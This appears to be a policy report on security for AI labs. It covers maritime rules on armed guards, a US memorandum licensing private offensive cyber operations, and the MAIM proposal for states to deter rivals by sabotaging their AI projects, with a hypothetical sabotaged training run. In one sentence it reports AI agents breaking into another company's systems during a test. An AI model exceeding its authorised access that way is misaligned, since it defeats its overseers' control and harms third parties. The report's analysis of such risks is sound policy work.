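The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, "strongly discouraged" guns on merchant ships in its 1993 guidance, and in 2009 it still wanted governments to discourage seafarers from carrying them. By May 2011, according to IMO's *Private Armed Security*, it neither endorsed nor condemned armed guards. Shipowners had hired them anyway, and the agency turned to limiting the harm they might cause. IMO's *Revised Interim Guidance to Shipowners, Ship Operators and Shipmasters* (2012) raised concerns that the security industry was growing rapidly and that companies varied widely in competence.

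IMO's guidance isn't binding. The country where a ship is registered, called the flag state, decides whether guards may come aboard, and countries along the route have their own laws on weapons. British ships, for example, need a Home Office firearms authorisation for their guards and must give the transport ministry a counter-piracy plan, according to the UK government's *Interim guidance for UK flagged shipping on the use of armed guards*. Cusumano and Ruzza's *Contractors as a Second Best Option* (2015) explains that Italy preferred to send navy teams at the shipowners' expense and allowed private guards when those teams weren't available.

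IMO also didn't want security companies to certify themselves, so it asked the International Organization for Standardization to write a standard. ISO 28007 came out in provisional form in 2012 and in full in 2015. Auditors can check security companies against it, but data centres still have no equivalent standard.

IMO advises shipowners not to hire armed guards until they have used every other practical protection and then carried out a risk assessment that covers accidents, legal liability and "the potential for escalation of the situation at hand".

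### The four rules

*The 100 Series Rules* (2013) are a model set of rules for guards on ships anywhere in the world, subject to the flag state's law. There are four, numbered 100 to 103:

- Rule 100: if there is an actual, perceived or threatened attack, the leader of the guards tells the master (the ship's captain) that he intends to invoke the rules.
- Rule 101: if a boat behaves like an attacker's, the guards may give warnings without gunfire. They can use the radio, loudhailers, flares, lights or fire hoses, and can hold up their weapons for the other crew to see. The ship can also turn away.
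- Rule 102: if the leader thinks warning shots may deter the attack, guards may fire them after a spoken warning. They must aim at a safe distance from the boat and fire no more rounds than necessary.
- Rule 103: if an attack is under way or imminent, guards may use reasonable and necessary force in self-defence, with lethal force as a last resort.

Guards don't have to follow these steps in order. If pirates open fire from close range, the guards don't have to warn them by loudhailer first. But where circumstances allow, guards should identify a suspicious boat as a potential threat before they invoke the rules, because most small boats at sea are fishing boats.

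The tests of necessity and reasonableness are much the same as in ordinary self-defence law. Force must be limited in degree, intensity and duration, and must match the threat. An attack is imminent only when the need for defence is "manifest, instant and overwhelming", wording close to what governments have long used for self-defence between states. Before using lethal force, a guard must honestly and reasonably believe that someone's life is in imminent danger.

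An attack means force likely to cause death, serious injury or abduction. Stealing cargo does not count. The rules are less clear about abduction, the Somali pirates' main business, because it counts as an attack but lethal force still requires a threat to life. In practice, men who board a ship with rifles usually pose a threat of both abduction and death.

These tests all concern what the boat does, so the guards can defend the ship without determining who the attackers are or whom they work for.

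### The master's authority and the duty to report

The master stays in command of the ship and can order the guards to cease fire at any time, but a guard keeps the right of self-defence even after that order. Each guard alone is responsible for a decision to use force, and can't expect the master's wishes to excuse him if he shoots a fisherman.

IMO's *Interim Guidance to Private Maritime Security Companies* (2012) recommends that the shipowner, the master and the security company all sign a plan of graduated response before the guards board. This is worth copying on land, because the guards and their client should agree on when to shoot before an attack happens.

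The 100 Series Rules contain no duty to report, so the reporting procedure comes from IMO's guidance. The master should log every shot, including accidental ones, and the incident report should include the events that led to the shooting, any injuries and statements from all witnesses. The owner then forwards the report to the flag state. IMO also wants guards to carry cameras or other recording equipment where practicable. Guards who have shot someone have a reason to slant their account, so the recordings and the crew's statements are important for checking it.

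### The shooting from the Enrica Lexie

On 15 February 2012 the Italian tanker *Enrica Lexie* was about 20 nautical miles off India, with six Italian marines aboard to protect it. A small boat approached on what looked like a collision course and didn't respond to warnings. The crew thought pirates were attacking. The marines opened fire and killed two men on the boat, which turned out to be an Indian fishing vessel, the *St Antony*.

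When the tanker docked at Kochi, Indian police arrested two of the marines and charged them with murder. Indian courts rejected Italy's claim that the men had immunity, and in 2015 Italy took the dispute to arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

In its May 2020 award, the tribunal found that both countries had jurisdiction over the shooting, which had begun on an Italian ship and ended on an Indian one (*In re Arbitration Between the Italian Republic and the Republic of India*, American Journal of International Law). According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of the Operative Part (Dispositif) of the Arbitral Tribunal’s Award* (2020), the arbitrators held by three to two that the marines had immunity as state officials and that India must stop prosecuting them. They held unanimously that Italy had violated the *St Antony*'s freedom of navigation and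 that India was entitled to compensation for the deaths, the damage and the harm to the surviving crew. Italy had promised to resume its own criminal investigation, and a judge in Rome dismissed the case in January 2022.

According to Just Security's *Part 1*, a legal analysis of the award, the majority found the marines immune because their acts were attributable to Italy. They had acted for Italy in the course of their official duties, so India's claim was against Italy rather than the marines. The two dissenters thought the marines had been providing a commercial service, because the Italian defence ministry had supplied them under an agreement with the shipowners' association.

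### Why a private guard is in a weaker position

A private guard who had fired the same shots could have faced a murder trial in India. The guard works for a security company hired by a shipowner, and the flag state's permission to carry a rifle doesn't make him its official. The 100 Series Rules also state that they give no immunity to anyone who uses force unlawfully. A guard might have immunity if a government formally gave him public powers, but hardly any company should plan on that. Two of the five arbitrators would have denied immunity even to serving marines.

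Military rules of engagement are a government's orders to its forces, and they can authorise force to carry out a mission as well as for self-defence. Rules for private guards describe what the law of self-defence will probably accept, but they do not authorise force themselves. A court decides afterwards whether the guard acted lawfully.

Soldiers may therefore look like the safer choice, but their government is responsible for their mistakes. Two deaths on a fishing boat led to an eight-year legal dispute between Italy and India. If a private guard had fired, the criminal case would still have been serious, but India would have had less reason to treat it as a dispute with Italy. An AI company that asks for troops to guard its facilities should expect the same trade-off.

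The shooting also shows a weakness in any graduated sequence. The marines took the boat's failure to respond as hostile, but people may not respond because they missed the warning or didn't understand it. Before taking the next step against an opponent that hasn't responded, a company should check that its last warning arrived.

### Whether the guards reduced hijackings

Somali pirates hijacked far fewer ships after 2011, as armed guards became common. People in the shipping industry have often claimed that the pirates never captured a ship with armed guards aboard. But other measures may also have contributed to the decline. Navies were patrolling the area, many ships sailed through it faster, and crews put up barriers to make boarding harder and prepared fortified rooms where they could lock themselves in.

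These causes are hard to separate, partly because IMO told owners to adopt the other protections before hiring guards, so guarded ships that followed this advice had both. IMO's guidance cites naval data showing that the recommended protections can make "a significant difference", but it cites no such data for guards and calls them only a supplement.

Guards probably helped, since pirates in an open boat have good reason to avoid a rifle on a high deck. To measure how much, researchers would need to compare ships with and without guards that were otherwise similar and had the same route, speed and barriers. Even a clear difference might partly reflect pirates choosing unguarded ships instead, in which case the guards would have shifted some attacks to other ships rather than prevented them.

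### An intruder in the power yard

Data centre operators are showing more interest in guards. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), an executive at Salute, a large supplier of data centre services, described "an incredible uptick" in inquiries about security. In the United States, owners largely choose their own physical protection, so they will also have to decide what their guards may do.

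Suppose a camera shows a man with bolt cutters at a data centre's fence at night. The guards turn on the lights, warn him over a loudspeaker and call the police. They take these first steps whether he is a copper thief, a protester or a saboteur working for a foreign state.

The intruder cuts the fence and runs to the transformers in the power yard. He could close the site for months by damaging them, but so far he is threatening only equipment. The guards should get staff away from the yard, lock the doors to the building and, where local law allows it, hold him for the police. Engineers may be able to switch the site to another power supply. A guard would be justified in shooting only if the man threatened somebody's life, for example by attacking a colleague with a weapon, and no lesser force would stop him. If he drops his tools and runs, the guards must stop using force.

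Warning shots are best left out of a data centre's security plan, because a stray bullet may hit a neighbour, whereas at sea it usually lands in the water. The case for arming guards is also weaker on land, where the police may arrive in minutes, while a ship may wait hours for a navy. UNSMS's *Armed Private Security Companies* (2026), part of the United Nations' security manual, permits armed private guards at UN premises only exceptionally and subjects them to the host country's law. Most data centres could sensibly start from the same position, with unarmed guards and a rehearsed plan for calling the police.

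Some companies may want a broader rule. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rules for the use of force* describes a template from IPOA, a trade association for private security companies, which also allowed force to protect "inherently dangerous property". A company that puts transformers or model weights in that category is likely to get somebody killed over property, because a guard can't judge on the spot what a thief might eventually do with a stolen drive.

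The guards also need one set of rules. OSAI, an office of the US Department of Homeland Security, found that the policies of contracted guards were sometimes inconsistent with those of the venues they protected. A data centre may have a landlord, an AI lab as its tenant and an outside guard company, each with its own policy. All three should sign a single plan in advance, as IMO recommends for ships. The plan should name the person who can order the guards to stop.

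### Soldiers, missiles and hackers

The 100 Series Rules define piracy as violence for private ends. Pirates want to make money and survive, so a warning shot gives them a good reason to leave. It is less likely to deter commandos, who are under orders and whose government can send more of them. Guards who fight soldiers or shoot at enemy drones in a war may also lose their legal protection from attack. If a military unit arrives, the guards should help people escape and leave the fighting to the armed forces.

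The rules also assume that guards and attackers can see each other. The crew launching a missile may be hundreds of miles away, too far for guards to warn them by loudspeaker. Brian Levine, a former US cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that there is a "minimal number of things" data centres can do against a bomb dropped by a fighter jet.

A hacker who steals a file rarely puts anyone's life in immediate danger, so Rule 103 would almost never apply. Locking an account is like raising a barrier on deck. The closest equivalent to a warning shot would be entering the computer the hacker is using to leave a message or disable a program. A guard at sea can aim at empty water, but that computer, like the server in Taiwan, may belong to an innocent company.

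## The US programme for private offensive cyber operations, August 2026

An American company that enters a hacker's computer, even just to disable a program, probably commits a federal crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids entering computers without authorisation, with no exception for victims of hacking. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme that would get round this ban by having selected companies break into foreign criminals' computers as US government contractors.

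### What a victim may do

The main distinction is between acting on the company's own network and acting on someone else's. On its own network, a company may lock intruders out and also set traps, such as a honeypot (a decoy computer that looks valuable) or a canary token (a file or link that sends an alert when somebody opens it). An AI lab could label a worthless file as model weights and wait for a thief to open it. If the file also searched the thief's disk, the lab would be hacking back, which Lawfare, a website on law and national security, says typically involves taking action on someone else's network. A company can easily do this by accident, and *License to Hack*, a client note from the law firm Crowell, advises companies to audit their traps.

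Mondaq's *License To Hack?*, another version of the same note, gives clearer examples of what the law has forbidden: flooding an attacker's servers with traffic, planting malware in return, and secretly entering the attacker's systems.

A company that wants to disable servers it doesn't own can go to court instead. It sues the hackers, often without knowing their names, and asks a judge to order the firms that manage the hackers' web addresses to transfer or disable those addresses. Microsoft has done this since 2010. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers the New Frontier of US Cyber Statecraft* mentions a court-approved takedown by Google in January 2026.

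Seizure also works against hackers who serve a state. In October 2024 Microsoft and the Justice Department took more than 100 web addresses from a group that Western governments had linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. A judge can order a seizure because the addresses are being used for hacking, even if nobody can prove who employs the hackers. But an American order doesn't bind a hosting firm in Russia, and hackers can register new addresses within days. Even so, court-ordered seizure is the best way for most companies to act outside their own networks, because a judge sees the evidence before anyone switches anything off.

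### The bill that would have allowed hacking back

Some members of Congress wanted to go further. Tom Graves, a Republican from Georgia, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty bill in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have given the victim of a persistent intrusion a defence against criminal charges for entering the attacker's computer, if the victim was trying to identify the attacker, interrupt the attack or study the attacker's methods. It came with several safeguards:

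- The victim had to notify the FBI beforehand and wait for it to acknowledge the notice.
- The victim could not destroy other people's data, recklessly injure anyone or endanger public safety.
- On an intermediary's computer, such as a hijacked server, the victim could do no more than the reconnaissance needed to trace the attack.
- Anyone harmed could still sue.
- The exemption would lapse after two years unless Congress renewed it.

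The bill, which Congress never passed, seems to have allowed a victim to delete its own stolen files. An AI lab would want to do the same with copied weights. The bill's weakness was that the FBI only had to acknowledge the notice, so a company that had blamed the wrong person could have gone ahead without any official agreeing with it.

### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

The Trump administration's March 2026 cyber strategy promised to "unleash the private sector", but Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said soon afterwards that he was not talking about companies running offensive campaigns. In August, Trump signed *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a White House memorandum that directs officials to let vetted American companies run roughly that kind of campaign.

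The programme has two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. A company must pass vetting and sign a contract with one of the departments. It can then propose operations, but the directors must review each one and approve it in writing before the company acts. Mondaq's *Navigating The New Presidential Memorandum On Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* therefore says that the memorandum does not authorise hacking back. That is right if hacking back means a victim deciding on its own to act, although an approved operation may affect the target's computer in the same way.

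The directors can approve two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, the company secretly enters a computer to collect information, perhaps for a later attack. In an effects operation, it manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or the data on them. The definition includes industrial control systems, so an operation could affect machinery as well as files.

The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The public text doesn't state whether a more senior official could approve one. A company must stop and report if it finds it has gone beyond the approved plan, for example by entering a computer in the United States.

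The departments can, but do not have to, require a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which the company would forfeit if it broke its contract. Several news reports described the bond as compulsory. Losing $1 million would worry a start-up with ten employees but not a large technology company.

An AI lab could use the programme without joining it. Participating companies may make commercial agreements with other firms, take threat information from them and use it to propose operations. A lab that had lost data to a ransomware gang could give its logs to a participating security company, which might get permission to break into the gang's servers. The security company would have to disclose the agreement to the government. The gang might still hold the lab responsible, even though the lab itself had not broken into anything.

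### Whether anything has happened yet

The departments had 60 days, until 11 October, to write the operating procedures, and no operation may go ahead without them. It is unclear whether the departments met the deadline. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 15 October that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. The procedures may exist without the public knowing, since a classified annex to the memorandum governs much of the process.

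No operation by a participating company is publicly known. On 25 November, Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) described new hiring, a reorganisation and the FBI's claim to have seized nearly $17 billion in a campaign against scammers, but it mentioned no private hacking. Trump had also removed Cairncross, the national cyber director, that month. This probably didn't help, because the director is one of the two officials who are supposed to receive the programme's yearly report, first due in February 2027.

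### Who counts as a target

The programme covers foreign groups that commit "cyber-enabled crime" against the US government, Americans or American interests. The memorandum doesn't define the term, but stealing model weights by hacking would presumably qualify. The programme excludes any group that is "an institutional part of a foreign government" or "wholly operated under a foreign government's direction". Officials must assume that neither exclusion applies unless "clear intelligence" establishes the group's connection to a government.

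CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* reads this as a ban on attacking any group associated with a state. The text is narrower, because "wholly" leaves in every group that a government directs only some of the time. Suppose that three kinds of attacker had broken into an AI lab:

| Attacker | What US intelligence has established | Eligible under the public text? |
|---|---|---|
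| Military hacking unit | It belongs to the armed forces | No |
| The same unit, posing as criminals | Suspicions, but nothing clear | Yes |
| Contractor | A ministry orders some of its hacks, and it does others for profit | Yes |
| The same contractor | A ministry directs everything it does | No |
| Ransomware gang | The local police leave it alone | Yes |

Misidentifying the military unit is the most dangerous mistake. The first two rows describe the same unit and differ only in what American officials can prove about it. If they can't identify it as military, the presumption makes it an eligible target, and a private company may end up attacking a foreign army. The approval might still be valid under US law, but it would not bind the foreign government, which knows the computers belong to its army.

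The contractor is a harder case because the memorandum classifies the group as a whole, while international law generally assesses each operation separately. If the ministry ordered the theft from the lab, the theft may legally be the foreign state's act, yet the contractor remains an eligible target because it also robs banks in its own time. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff, 2026) suggests that the presumption may point towards operations against states' proxies.

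Such contractors are not rare. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two FSB officers with directing and protecting criminals who helped breach Yahoo. One of the hackers allegedly also broke into accounts for his own profit. The US Treasury has said that Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the crime group Evil Corp, worked for the FSB while his group stole money. Michael Daniel, a White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, said in Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (2026) that determining how hackers relate to the Russian government "is often impossible".

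The programme is meant for targets like the tolerated gang. A government that tolerates a gang isn't necessarily directing it, so the gang stays eligible even if its leader is friendly with the chief of police. The doubt is about the computers the gang uses, because criminals often work through hijacked machines, much as the intruders at Google in 2009 apparently used a server in Taiwan. The published rules on when to stop an operation protect Americans and computers in the United States, but they don't give the same protection to, say, a Brazilian clinic whose server a gang has taken over. Officials must still check that operations comply with international law. Graves's bill was better on this point because it named intermediaries and limited what a company could do to them.

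The classified annex may contain stricter tests, but a company can't rely on them unless it has seen them. CSIS sensibly recommends that the government draw up a list of permitted targets and share the intelligence behind it.

### The comparison with privateers

Supporters of private hacking often invoke letters of marque, licences that governments once gave private shipowners to capture enemy ships and keep much of the proceeds. The US Constitution still lets Congress issue them, although the main European powers renounced privateering in 1856. According to KMUW's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026), two Republican congressmen have proposed bills for cyber "privateers" since Trump returned to office.

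The memorandum is more restrictive than a letter of marque. A privateer chose which enemy ships to chase, while a participating company needs written approval for every operation. Nothing in the memorandum lets the company keep what it seizes. If the government decided to pay companies a share of recovered cryptocurrency, the programme would look much more like privateering, and companies would have a reason to find criminals wherever there was money.

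Like the companies, privateers had to post a bond, but their rules were better in one respect. They had to bring a captured ship before a prize court, which decided whether the capture was lawful. Under the memorandum, no court routinely checks afterwards whether a company attacked the right foreigner.

### The case for using private companies

Governments have not stopped cybercrime. American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to it in 2025, according to the White House fact sheet on the programme, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*. Many of the criminals live where the FBI can't arrest them. Private companies run much of the infrastructure the criminals use, and some have intelligence that CSIS compares to a state's.

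Private companies can also add people and speed. The memorandum directs officials to include small firms as well as large ones, and CSIS argues that the current government contracting system excludes start-ups with useful skills. Companies already sell tools and access to the government, so the change is smaller than it looks.

Daniel sees a diplomatic advantage too. If an American operation damages a Russian gang, Moscow can either admit that it has ties to the gang or put up with the damage. This only works if the target is a gang, and he warns that an accidental strike on Russian intelligence officers could have much greater consequences.

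Speed is a weaker argument for the programme than it sounds. CSIS estimates that working out how a group relates to a state could take months, and the criminals may have moved by then. The company must then wait for two departments, and for checks that it won't disrupt an American intelligence operation or upset diplomacy. In 2025 the defence secretary briefly paused military cyber operations against Russia during talks on Ukraine, and a similar pause could delay a company's plan. If officials skip these steps to move faster, they will make more mistakes.

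The skill of private companies is a better argument for using them, particularly for watching criminals. Arthur Tellis, a former Pentagon official, told KMUW that companies would probably be better at surveillance than at disrupting criminal groups. CSIS proposes starting with a pilot that seizes criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. That seems like the right place to start, because seizing a wallet is less likely to damage a hospital than wiping a server.

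### What the company risks

Justin Sherman, who runs a research firm in Washington and favours a more aggressive American stance towards Russia, still expects mistakes. He told Defense One that with incomplete information "you're bound to get it wrong some of the time." AI tools could make errors faster than people can correct them. Crowell warns that autonomous tools may exceed the approved limits, and a company could then lose its bond or be sued. The warning is plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test a month before Trump signed the memorandum.

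Attackers may also retaliate against the company. Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, said that companies could "paint the target on themselves" if their role became known, and that secrecy rules wouldn't stop an adversary from exposing them. Businesses have told officials that they also fear for their staff, especially if the targets include Mexican drug cartels. Steptoe adds that adversaries who work with criminals could escalate their own campaigns in response, which could affect companies outside the programme. An AI lab that stayed out might therefore be harmed in response to an operation it didn't know about.

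American permission also doesn't protect anyone from foreign courts. Engadget's *US government to allow private companies to carry out cyberattacks* notes that the memorandum doesn't explain what happens if another country charges a company or its employees. The United States has charged many foreign hackers who worked for their governments, including the North Korean programmer accused over the Sony hack, and other countries might do the same. If Russia charged an engineer, she might have to avoid every country that would extradite her there.

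Companies' legal protection within the US is also uncertain. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act still applies, because Trump can't repeal it by memorandum. The Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity by law enforcement agencies. The memorandum describes the programme in nearly the same words, evidently so that the exemption will cover the contractors. A written approval would be a strong defence for a company that followed it. But prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so a later administration could decide that the operation was unlawful.

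The memorandum also states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a company must get any legal protection, or money to defend itself, from its contract or from Congress. Mondaq finds no protection against civil suits over damage to third parties. It adds that if prosecutors later put the hackers on trial, a court might make the company reveal its tools and the names of its staff. *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*, the title of an October article by Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026), is fair advice. CSIS wants Congress to give participants blanket legal protection for a year and then reconsider it. That would help the companies, but if it covered civil suits, the owner of a wrongly wiped server would need another way to claim compensation, preferably from the government.

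For an AI lab, these risks outweigh the benefits of taking part. A lab employs people from many countries, has secrets that states want, and needs foreign customers to believe that it won't use their data against them. It can give the FBI evidence without becoming a contractor, and it can ask a court to seize the internet addresses that attackers use.

### When the company's hack is an American act

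The exemption protects companies under American law only if the operation is the government's own, so the memorandum requires them to act on the government's behalf and under federal "control and oversight". That wording also makes the United States answerable abroad for what the companies do. Proving instructions, direction or control under article 8 of the International Law Commission's text is usually the hardest part of a case against a state, but the president's published memorandum already provides most of the proof.

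If an approved operation hits the wrong target, it is still an act of the United States. The injured state can hold the United States responsible even if Washington and the contractor might dispute who should pay. Responsibility is less clear if the company exceeds its instructions. Its actions beyond them would still be attributed to the United States if it was exercising governmental authority under article 5, which is plausible for a firm that does police work, but perhaps not if it was merely a contractor acting on instructions.

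Responsibility in this sense doesn't automatically make the operation unlawful. The other state can always expel diplomats, but it may take countermeasures only if the operation also violated an obligation owed to it. Governments disagree about whether merely entering a computer in another country violates such an obligation, but destroying a ministry's data would be a much clearer violation. The injured state may not be the one that shelters the criminals. If a Russian gang rents a server in Germany and an American contractor wipes it, Germany has a stronger complaint than Russia.

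State responsibility could in principle help the contractor's employees, because they might claim immunity for official acts, as the Italian marines on the *Enrica Lexie* did. However, a private company's hacker would have a weaker claim than a serving marine.

The programme may also make unauthorised hacking more dangerous. Before August 2026, if an American company broke into a Chinese server on its own initiative, Washington could credibly say that the company had broken the law. Now the published programme gives Beijing reason to suspect that Washington secretly approved the intrusion. The US government could reduce the danger by prosecuting companies that hack without permission, and by privately telling the affected government when the US had no part in an intrusion.

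### China's revised mobilisation law

On 28 August, 16 days after Trump signed the memorandum, China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law for the first time since 2010. The law governs how the state calls on civilians and civilian resources for defence. The Fair Observer commentary *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* calls the revision "a similar move". It raises the concern that China may be adapting its old idea of "people's war", in which the whole population takes part, to AI and cyberspace.

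The dates are poor evidence that China was responding to the United States. Revising a national law usually takes far longer than 16 days, so Chinese officials had almost certainly begun before August. The two measures also differ, because the American programme is voluntary and aimed at criminals, while a mobilisation law lets a state demand help from its citizens and companies in an emergency.

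The comparison is more useful for understanding how each side may see the other. American officials already suspect Chinese technology companies of working for the state, and a law on mobilising civilians gives them another reason. Chinese officials can now cite a presidential memorandum that invites American companies, large and small, to hack foreigners for their government. An American AI lab that has never applied to join may have trouble convincing them that it is only a business. It could at least state publicly that it does not take part in such operations, if this is true and it also refuses to propose targets through others.

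## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: a proposal for deterrence by threat of sabotage

The American programme rules out foreign governments as targets, at least when officials can recognise them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to attack one another's AI projects themselves. They argue that a state which fears a rival's bid for dominance through AI will threaten to disable the rival's project, and that such threats can persuade both sides to hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Most of the projects they have in mind belong to private companies, but their theory is about governments, and they say little about what the companies should do.

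### The argument for MAIM

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A state disables the rival's project before it succeeds, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The argument has five steps:

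1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it might overcome even its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. The rivals can't rely on its promises, so they will treat the project as a threat to their survival.
3. The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. It could also produce an AI that nobody controls, which would threaten the state's allies too.
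4. Rivals can interfere, because the most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, and most labs have lax security.
5. Each government knows all this, so it holds back from starting a recursion.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney couldn't tell whether Mutual Assured AI Malfunction was a prediction or a recommendation. It is partly a prediction that states will threaten sabotage anyway and partly a set of suggestions for making those threats less dangerous, but it isn't a call to attack anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement will last for some years, until governments can move to one they can verify.

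The first step is open to doubt. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in spring 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States, could probably steal an American model, and could protect enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that once AI does the research, a six-month lead could become an enormous one. They may be right, but the argument then depends on how fast AI-run research would progress, which nobody has observed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that very fast progress makes it more likely that the developer loses control of its AI, in which case no state dominates the others. That risk weakens the case for racing, but it also gives rivals another reason to interfere.

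### The ladder and the measures for stability

The proposed escalation ladder starts with espionage. It then moves to covert sabotage, which makes a project perform badly without revealing why, and then to open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres are a last resort, though the ladder has a further step, wider conflict, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to understand this ladder in advance. A government that knows an open cyberattack is meant to come before a missile strike may take it as a warning rather than the start of a war. They also want states to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer bystanders, though this would do little to protect the engineers inside.

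Their third measure is verification, which would let a state distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a popular chatbot. It could include checks on where AI chips are and, later, AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that stability depends on how much each side can see, how well it can sabotage, and the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond what its rivals will accept. If a rival needs three months to notice and disable a project but the breakout time is two months, the threat fails because sabotage would come too late. States could lengthen the breakout time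 by dismantling some data centres, as navies once scrapped ships under treaties, or notice projects sooner by letting each other monitor more.

### The lab as target and messenger

Barnett and Scher point out that under this proposal, a lab's security would have to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for foreign states to see what the lab is doing and sabotage it. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, which is about where OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly are.

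No company should stay vulnerable to sabotage on purpose. It can't leave a gap that only responsible governments will use, and a state that gets in to check on progress can also copy the weights. If governments want to reassure each other, they should negotiate inspections, which would let a rival see what it needs to see without leaving the lab open to everyone else. The lab could then keep improving its security.

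The lab also holds most of the evidence. An intruder who reads documents about the training cluster may be planning a theft, preparing for sabotage that may never happen, or checking whether the lab has started a recursion. These look much the same in the logs. Even a completed theft is ambiguous. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that stealing weights is arguably a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between states. The lab should remove the intruder in every case, but it shouldn't tell its government that an attack on the data centre is coming merely because someone has read documents about the cluster.

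### A training run that fails

Suppose a lab is five weeks into a two-month training run when the model's test results begin to worsen. Engineers find that a setting in the program that feeds the model data was changed one night through the account of an employee who was on holiday. An old automated script might have made the change by accident. A criminal who has not yet sent a ransom demand might have made it. Or a foreign intelligence service might have made it to slow the project down, or to warn the American government that it had gone too far.

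A hypothetical example illustrates how little the lab knows. Suppose that of 100 such failures, 95 are faults, four are crimes and one is a state operation, and that an unexplained login appears in 2 percent of faults but in half of crimes and state operations. Among the failures with such a login, about 43 percent would still be faults, 45 percent crimes and 11 percent state operations. The login raises the probability of a state operation from 1 percent to about 11 percent, which is a good reason to call the authorities but far too little to justify an accusation.

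The lab can respond in three ways, and the danger of each depends on what really happened:

| What happened | The lab publicly accuses a state | The lab says nothing | The lab reports in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault | An innocent government may suspect a pretext for an attack on it | It loses only time | Officials waste some effort |
| A crime | Investigators may look in the wrong place | The criminal can try the same thing at another lab | Other labs can get a warning |
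| A state's warning | Both governments come under pressure to look tough | The state may think Washington ignored it and do something worse | The governments can talk before anyone restarts the run |

A busy lab will naturally stay silent about a failure, since most failures really are faults. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the results of training are hard to predict even without bugs, which makes sabotage harder to detect. But this also hides the warning that the sabotage was meant to send. If the engineers fix the setting and carry on, the American government never learns that anyone warned it, while the other state sees its warning apparently fail. Covert sabotage can delay a project, but it is a poor way to communicate unless the saboteur's government also contacts Washington privately. Officials would then need the lab's logs to check the claim.

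A confidential report is therefore the best of the three, but officials may read too much into it, leak it, or order a secret reprisal without telling the lab. In the report, the lab should separate what its engineers found from what they suspect, list the innocent explanations, give rough odds, and say when it intends to restart.

Restarting work after a real warning could look like defiance. But a lab that stopped work until officials had explained every strange failure would cause the delay a saboteur wanted. A sensible compromise would be to wait a short, fixed time, perhaps three days, and then continue from a copy known to be clean unless the government gives a reason not to. If the lost work is costly enough that shareholders must be told, the company can disclose the cost without guessing who was responsible.

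### Unclear thresholds

Nuclear deterrence had an unmistakable red line, the launch of a weapon. But AI advances in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could approach superintelligence without ever taking one big enough to provoke an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line because it means a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human researchers. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

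A vague threat can work when nobody would do the forbidden act by accident. But a lab automates its research one task at a time, for ordinary commercial reasons, so it could cross a vague limit unintentionally. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think we may already be seeing the early stages of an intelligence explosion, because AI agents now do so much of the programming in AI development. A company can't know how to comply with a limit that its government and a foreign government are still discussing in private.

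The company's publicity may also affect where that line falls. Hendrycks and Khoja cite essays by the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that the labs are planning a recursion, and foreign analysts can read those essays too. An executive who tells investors or Congress that his company will secure lasting dominance for America gives a rival government a reason to consider sabotage. He would do better to describe accurately how much of the research AI does and what people still decide.

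### Poor visibility

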